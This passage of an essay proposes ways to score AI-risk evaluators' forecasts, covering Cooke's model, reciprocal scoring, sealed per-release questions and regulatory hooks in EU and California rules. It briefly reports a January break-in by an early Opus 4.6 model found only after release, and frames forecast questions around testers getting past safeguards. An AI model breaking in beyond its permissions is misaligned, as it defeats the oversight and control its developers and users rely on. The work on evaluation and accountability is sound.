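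Clemen's question about honesty is also fair. The model rewards honest answers over a large set of questions, but not necessarily on each question in a small set. Suppose an evaluator's ten honest 90% ranges would all contain the truth, five times in the lower half and five in the upper. The calibration score would be only 0.55, because 90% ranges should miss about one time in ten. The evaluator could raise the score to 0.68 by deliberately putting one range where the truth couldn't be. An AI company could discourage this by also scoring each range separately.

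The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and his co-authors calculated the weights separately for every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the weight to all of it. The 42 wins therefore support the method in general, but they don't show that a particular company has picked the right person.

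However, the differences between experts are too large to be pure noise. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the experts differed only because of luck or tiredness, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above 95% of the shuffled averages, while luck alone would produce two or three such studies. So experts who do better than their colleagues on some questions tend to do better on others too. But each expert answered all the questions in a single exercise, so the test can't show whether the same people would still be best a year later.

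Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tested the model on 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that weighting experts by performance can improve the results but is not guaranteed to. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argue that only experiments will settle whether weighting experts differently is useful.

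An AI company could run such a test with little extra effort, because many of its questions have answers within 90 days. It could start with equal weights, also calculate performance weights from past releases, and switch to them only if they keep doing better on new releases.

Whatever weights it uses, the company should average the evaluators' probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. If one evaluator expects between 0 and 1 serious incidents and another expects between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither of them believes. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities and also improves the best guess. Across 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging experts' middle values was 46% larger than the error from using the middle value of their equally weighted, combined distributions.

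### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Cooke's model assumes that people who do well on seed questions also do well on the questions that matter. That is doubtful for catastrophic risk, because near-term accuracy had little to do with views on catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to score forecasts on the unanswerable questions themselves. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and those who come closest earn the most.

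If the forecasters expect the other team to research a question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same and report what they find. But the teams could also settle on a lazy answer. If the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, everyone could win by writing zero or the first figure that appears in a search. Karger and colleagues show that in a simple model, one forecaster who always researches carefully is enough to prevent this, provided the others know such a person is taking part and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

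In their experiment, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as oil prices and Covid cases. Karger and colleagues randomly told one group that the five most accurate people would win $100. They told another group that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that the winners would be drawn by lot. The table shows each group's typical error on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

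| What earned the prize | Error of the best guess | Error across all five values given |
|---|---|---|
| Being close to the truth | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Being close to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The best guesses were about equally good whether people aimed at the truth or at the superforecasters, and both groups clearly beat the third group. Aiming at the truth worked slightly better on the other measure, which adds up how far all five values in a person's range were from the truth. That measure favours narrow ranges, so it can't show who was better calibrated.

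The experiment was also an easier test than a question about catastrophe would be. Everyone would know the answers within a month, and the superforecasters could win a prize for accuracy, so their answers gave the other group a target tied to the actual outcomes. When two teams are scored only against each other, the scoring doesn't penalize mistakes they share.

In Karger and colleagues' second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid, and how 13 policies would change that number. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 Americans died in the first nine months of that year. The teams' agreement on policies may still be useful, but it did not keep them from badly underestimating the pandemic.

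An AI company would have another problem, because its staff know things that outsiders don't. A forecaster who has seen a worrying internal test would do better to ignore it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, compared with 59% for a team of five. The company would have to give both teams the same evidence, which it may not want to do if one of them is from outside.

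Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, extend the method to judging which questions are worth asking, which explanations are insightful and which precautions would help most. Judging precautions may be its best use in a release decision. Two teams could each estimate the chance of a catastrophe if the company released the model as it is, and the chance if it first added a particular safeguard. The difference would show how much they think the safeguard reduces the risk, even if both estimates are too low.

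### A scheme for one release

A company could combine these methods in a scheme that takes each evaluator a few hours per release. Before seeing any test results, the evaluators would privately answer 18 fixed questions:

| Subject | Number and form | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests that nobody has yet run on the model | 6 ranges | Within days |
| Whether testers or users get past particular safeguards | 5 probabilities | 30 days after the start of testing or release |
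| Whether incidents of a defined class occur | 4 probabilities | 90 days after release |
| Whether an outside reviewer will agree with particular conclusions | 3 probabilities | When the review is complete |

The closest precedent comes from the trial with laboratory novices. Once the results were known, Parry and colleagues ranked their 77 forecasters by accuracy on 12 questions. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists was among them, so a company that had chosen its reviewers for their expertise in virology would have missed all 15.

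**Writing the questions.** An outside scorekeeper, such as a university, a testing institute or the regulator, should write the questions so that neither the evaluators nor the team that wants to launch can choose easy ones. About ten of the 18 questions should stay the same from release to release so that scores are comparable. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people who know the field review each question, and that experts be able to form a reasoned judgment about the answer but not guess it easily.

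The wording of each question has to leave little room for dispute. "Will the biology safeguards hold?" is too vague to score. A better question is "Within 40 hours of work, will any of five named teams get this version of the model to answer at least eight of the ten questions in the sealed biology set, as judged by two of three graders?" The scorekeeper should choose questions that could plausibly resolve either yes or no, since forecasts of very rare events reveal too little about an evaluator.

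**Freezing the wording.** Before testing begins, the scorekeeper stores the questions, the exact model version, and the rules for deciding the answers. It also publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. If an evaluator asks what a question means, the scorekeeper sends every evaluator the same reply and lets them revise their answers. This would prevent selective follow-up like Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4.6, when it went back only to the employees whose answers implied more risk.

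**Recording the answers.** Evaluators give a probability, which can be well below 1%, rather than choosing a category such as "unlikely". After the test results arrive, but before the release decision, they again answer the questions that are still unresolved. The company can then see how much the tests changed their answers and whether the new answers were more accurate.

Evaluators could also judge each other's ranges after recording their own. Lyon, Fidler and Burgman (2012), in *Judgement Swapping and Aggregation*, asked 22 philosophy students and staff to give 30 ranges each and say how confident they were that each range contained the true answer. Participants were overconfident by 24 percentage points about their own ranges but by only 9 points about someone else's. This was one small experiment, but the extra step adds little work.

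**Deciding the answers.** A panel of three people who don't know the predictions should decide how each question turned out. They shouldn't rely on the company's word that no incident occurred, because the company may not have looked. Questions about incidents should therefore specify a search, such as a review of a million randomly chosen transcripts on day 90. The panel should check again after a year, because some incidents are discovered late, as the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 was.

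If the company delays the release or changes the model, the scorekeeper cancels the questions about incidents, but testers still attack the old version.

**Calculating the scores.** The probabilities get a Brier score. For a 90% range, a suitable penalty is

width of the range + 20 × the distance by which the truth falls outside it.

If the true test score is 85, a range of 60 to 80 gets a penalty of 20 + 20 × 5 = 120, while a range of 50 to 90 gets only 40. If the true score is 70, the narrower range gets a penalty of 20 and the wider one still gets 40. This is a proper scoring rule, so evaluators can't expect to lower their penalty by missing deliberately.

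Some releases are harder to predict than others, so the scorekeeper subtracts the other evaluators' average penalty on the same question from each evaluator's penalty. It then averages within each release before averaging across releases, so that one broken safeguard that affects many answers doesn't dominate the record. The questions about the outside reviewer need a separate score, because an evaluator who agrees with the reviewer may still be wrong.

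With four releases a year, each evaluator would answer 48 yes-or-no questions. Answers about the same model tend to be wrong together, so if the correlation within a release is 0.1, the 48 answers carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. That is just enough to detect an evaluator who claims 80% confidence but is right 60% of the time. Detecting one who is right 70% of the time would take nearly four years, though an outside reviewer who answered the same kinds of questions for four companies could provide enough answers in one year.

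To protect the evaluators, the people deciding on the release should see the combined probabilities and the written reasons without names. Only the scorekeeper should know who gave which answer, and the launch team should have no say in choosing the evaluators. Evaluators would get their own scores in private. Paying a bonus for the best score would encourage exaggeration, and a single release is too little evidence to reward or punish anyone. If an evaluator leaves or loses the role, the scorekeeper should ask why, and tell the board or the regulator if the reason seems to be an unwelcome forecast.

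Anonymity would be weak in a team of five, where colleagues can often guess who wrote what. It also can't protect evaluators who speak up in meetings, as good evaluators should. The private record can at least show later whether evaluators were more worried in private than the official verdict suggests.

In Karger and colleagues' experiment, people trying to match the superforecasters' forecasts typically took 44 minutes to answer ten questions, and the superforecasters took two and a quarter hours. At those speeds, 18 questions would take between 80 minutes and four hours. The company would spend more on the scorekeeper, and on the testers if it doesn't already employ them, than on the evaluators' time.

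### Weather, credit ratings and intelligence

Weather services have scored their forecasts for decades. The US National Weather Service also reports the share of tornadoes it warned about and the share of its tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Forecasters could easily improve the first figure alone by warning constantly, or the second alone by hardly ever warning. An AI regulator would also need to track both missed dangers and false alarms, though false alarms are harder to identify when a company withholds the model.

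Credit-rating agencies are a closer parallel. They grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay, using grades such as AAA or BB, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 required agencies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose statistics on their performance, and the commission later standardised the format. For each class of borrower, an agency has to show how many borrowers with each grade defaulted or moved to another grade over one, three and ten years.

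Anyone can use tables of default rates by credit grade to check whether borrowers with low grades default more often than those with high grades, and to estimate the probability of default each grade stands for. AI companies could publish the same kind of table for "very low" and "low" risk, listing the serious incidents that followed each rating. The table would take many years to fill because a company issues only a few such ratings a year.

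Disclosure didn't change who paid for credit ratings. The rating agencies' good record also didn't carry over to new products. They had rated corporate bonds for most of a century when they began giving top grades to large numbers of complex mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. AI evaluators regularly face models with new abilities, so a regulator should report their scores on unfamiliar systems separately from their scores on routine updates.

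The US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted numerical probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them, according to Cooke and colleagues. The Canadian intelligence unit that Mandel and Barnes studied compared its analysts' probabilities with what happened and found that the analysts forecast well but should have been more confident. A company that collects probabilities but never scores them may, like the American agency, find no reason to keep collecting them.

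### What AI rules offer to build on

The European Union comes closest to requiring forecasts through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to creating, following and updating a framework for managing severe risks, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They divide each risk into tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must make these tiers measurable and define them in advance, so that they can't adjust their risk tolerance just before a release.

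The code also calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. A template framework from METR (2025), based mainly on the code, has a section for these estimates. At a meeting with the signatories, the European Commission discussed having developers use structured forecasting methods to produce them, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. Participants also considered combining the companies' estimates into an industry-wide view, as CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports.

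The Commission could score these estimates if it kept them and later recorded when each company reached the tier. It would have to use the definition of the tier that applied when the company made its forecast. Otherwise a company could avoid ever being wrong by changing the definition. This is a real possibility, since Anthropic used three definitions of its threshold for automated research in six months. A combined industry forecast would be more informative if each company submitted its estimate before seeing anyone else's.

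The EU rules also help show what happened after a model's release. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The AI Office could ask for the evaluators' sealed probabilities along with the risk report, then score them against the incident reports.

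California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, offers similar material. Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The law also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who assess such risks and report a serious danger, which gives staff evaluators some of the protection they need if they are to be scored. But it prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Even with that exception, a company's lawyers may still prefer "very low" to a number that could look bad in court. A regulator that wants honest probabilities may have to promise not to use a forecast as evidence against the company merely because it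 turned out wrong.

No US federal statute requires evaluators to record probabilities. The UK has no dedicated AI law, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers. Either government could still make sealed forecasts a condition of its own testing and ask its own evaluators to submit forecasts too. No leading AI developer appears to have published a scored record of its evaluators' forecasts.

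### Comparing the options

| Method | Main cost | Questions it can score | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with Brier and range scores | An outside scorekeeper, and a few hours per evaluator | 15 to 20 per release, most within 90 days | Influence which questions the scorekeeper asks or how it resolves them |
| Cooke's model | A trained analyst, often interviews, and about ten good seed questions | Quantities whose true values will be known | Offset overly wide ranges with a deliberate miss |
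| Reciprocal scoring | Two skilled teams with the same evidence | Any question, including the chance of a catastrophe | Agree on an answer in secret, or guess the obvious one |
| Published outcomes for each risk rating | Little beyond keeping track of incidents | A few ratings a year | Redefine the ratings, or avoid looking for incidents |

Fixed questions are the best place to start, because their scores depend on real outcomes and the other methods can reuse the answers. Each release adds six ranges for test scores, so after two releases there are 12, enough to use as seed questions for Cooke's model. Cooke and colleagues consider the arithmetic easy for anyone with a technical background, but they warn that the hardest part may be finding an analyst who can explain the method to executives.

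Reciprocal scoring is the only one of the four methods that can reward effort in estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It should be kept separate from the other three, because a forecaster can earn a perfect reciprocal score by making the same mistake as everyone else.

A regulator with little money could begin by requiring only that evaluators seal their probabilities before each release. It could score them later, when it had the staff, but it couldn't collect honest forecasts after the outcomes were known.
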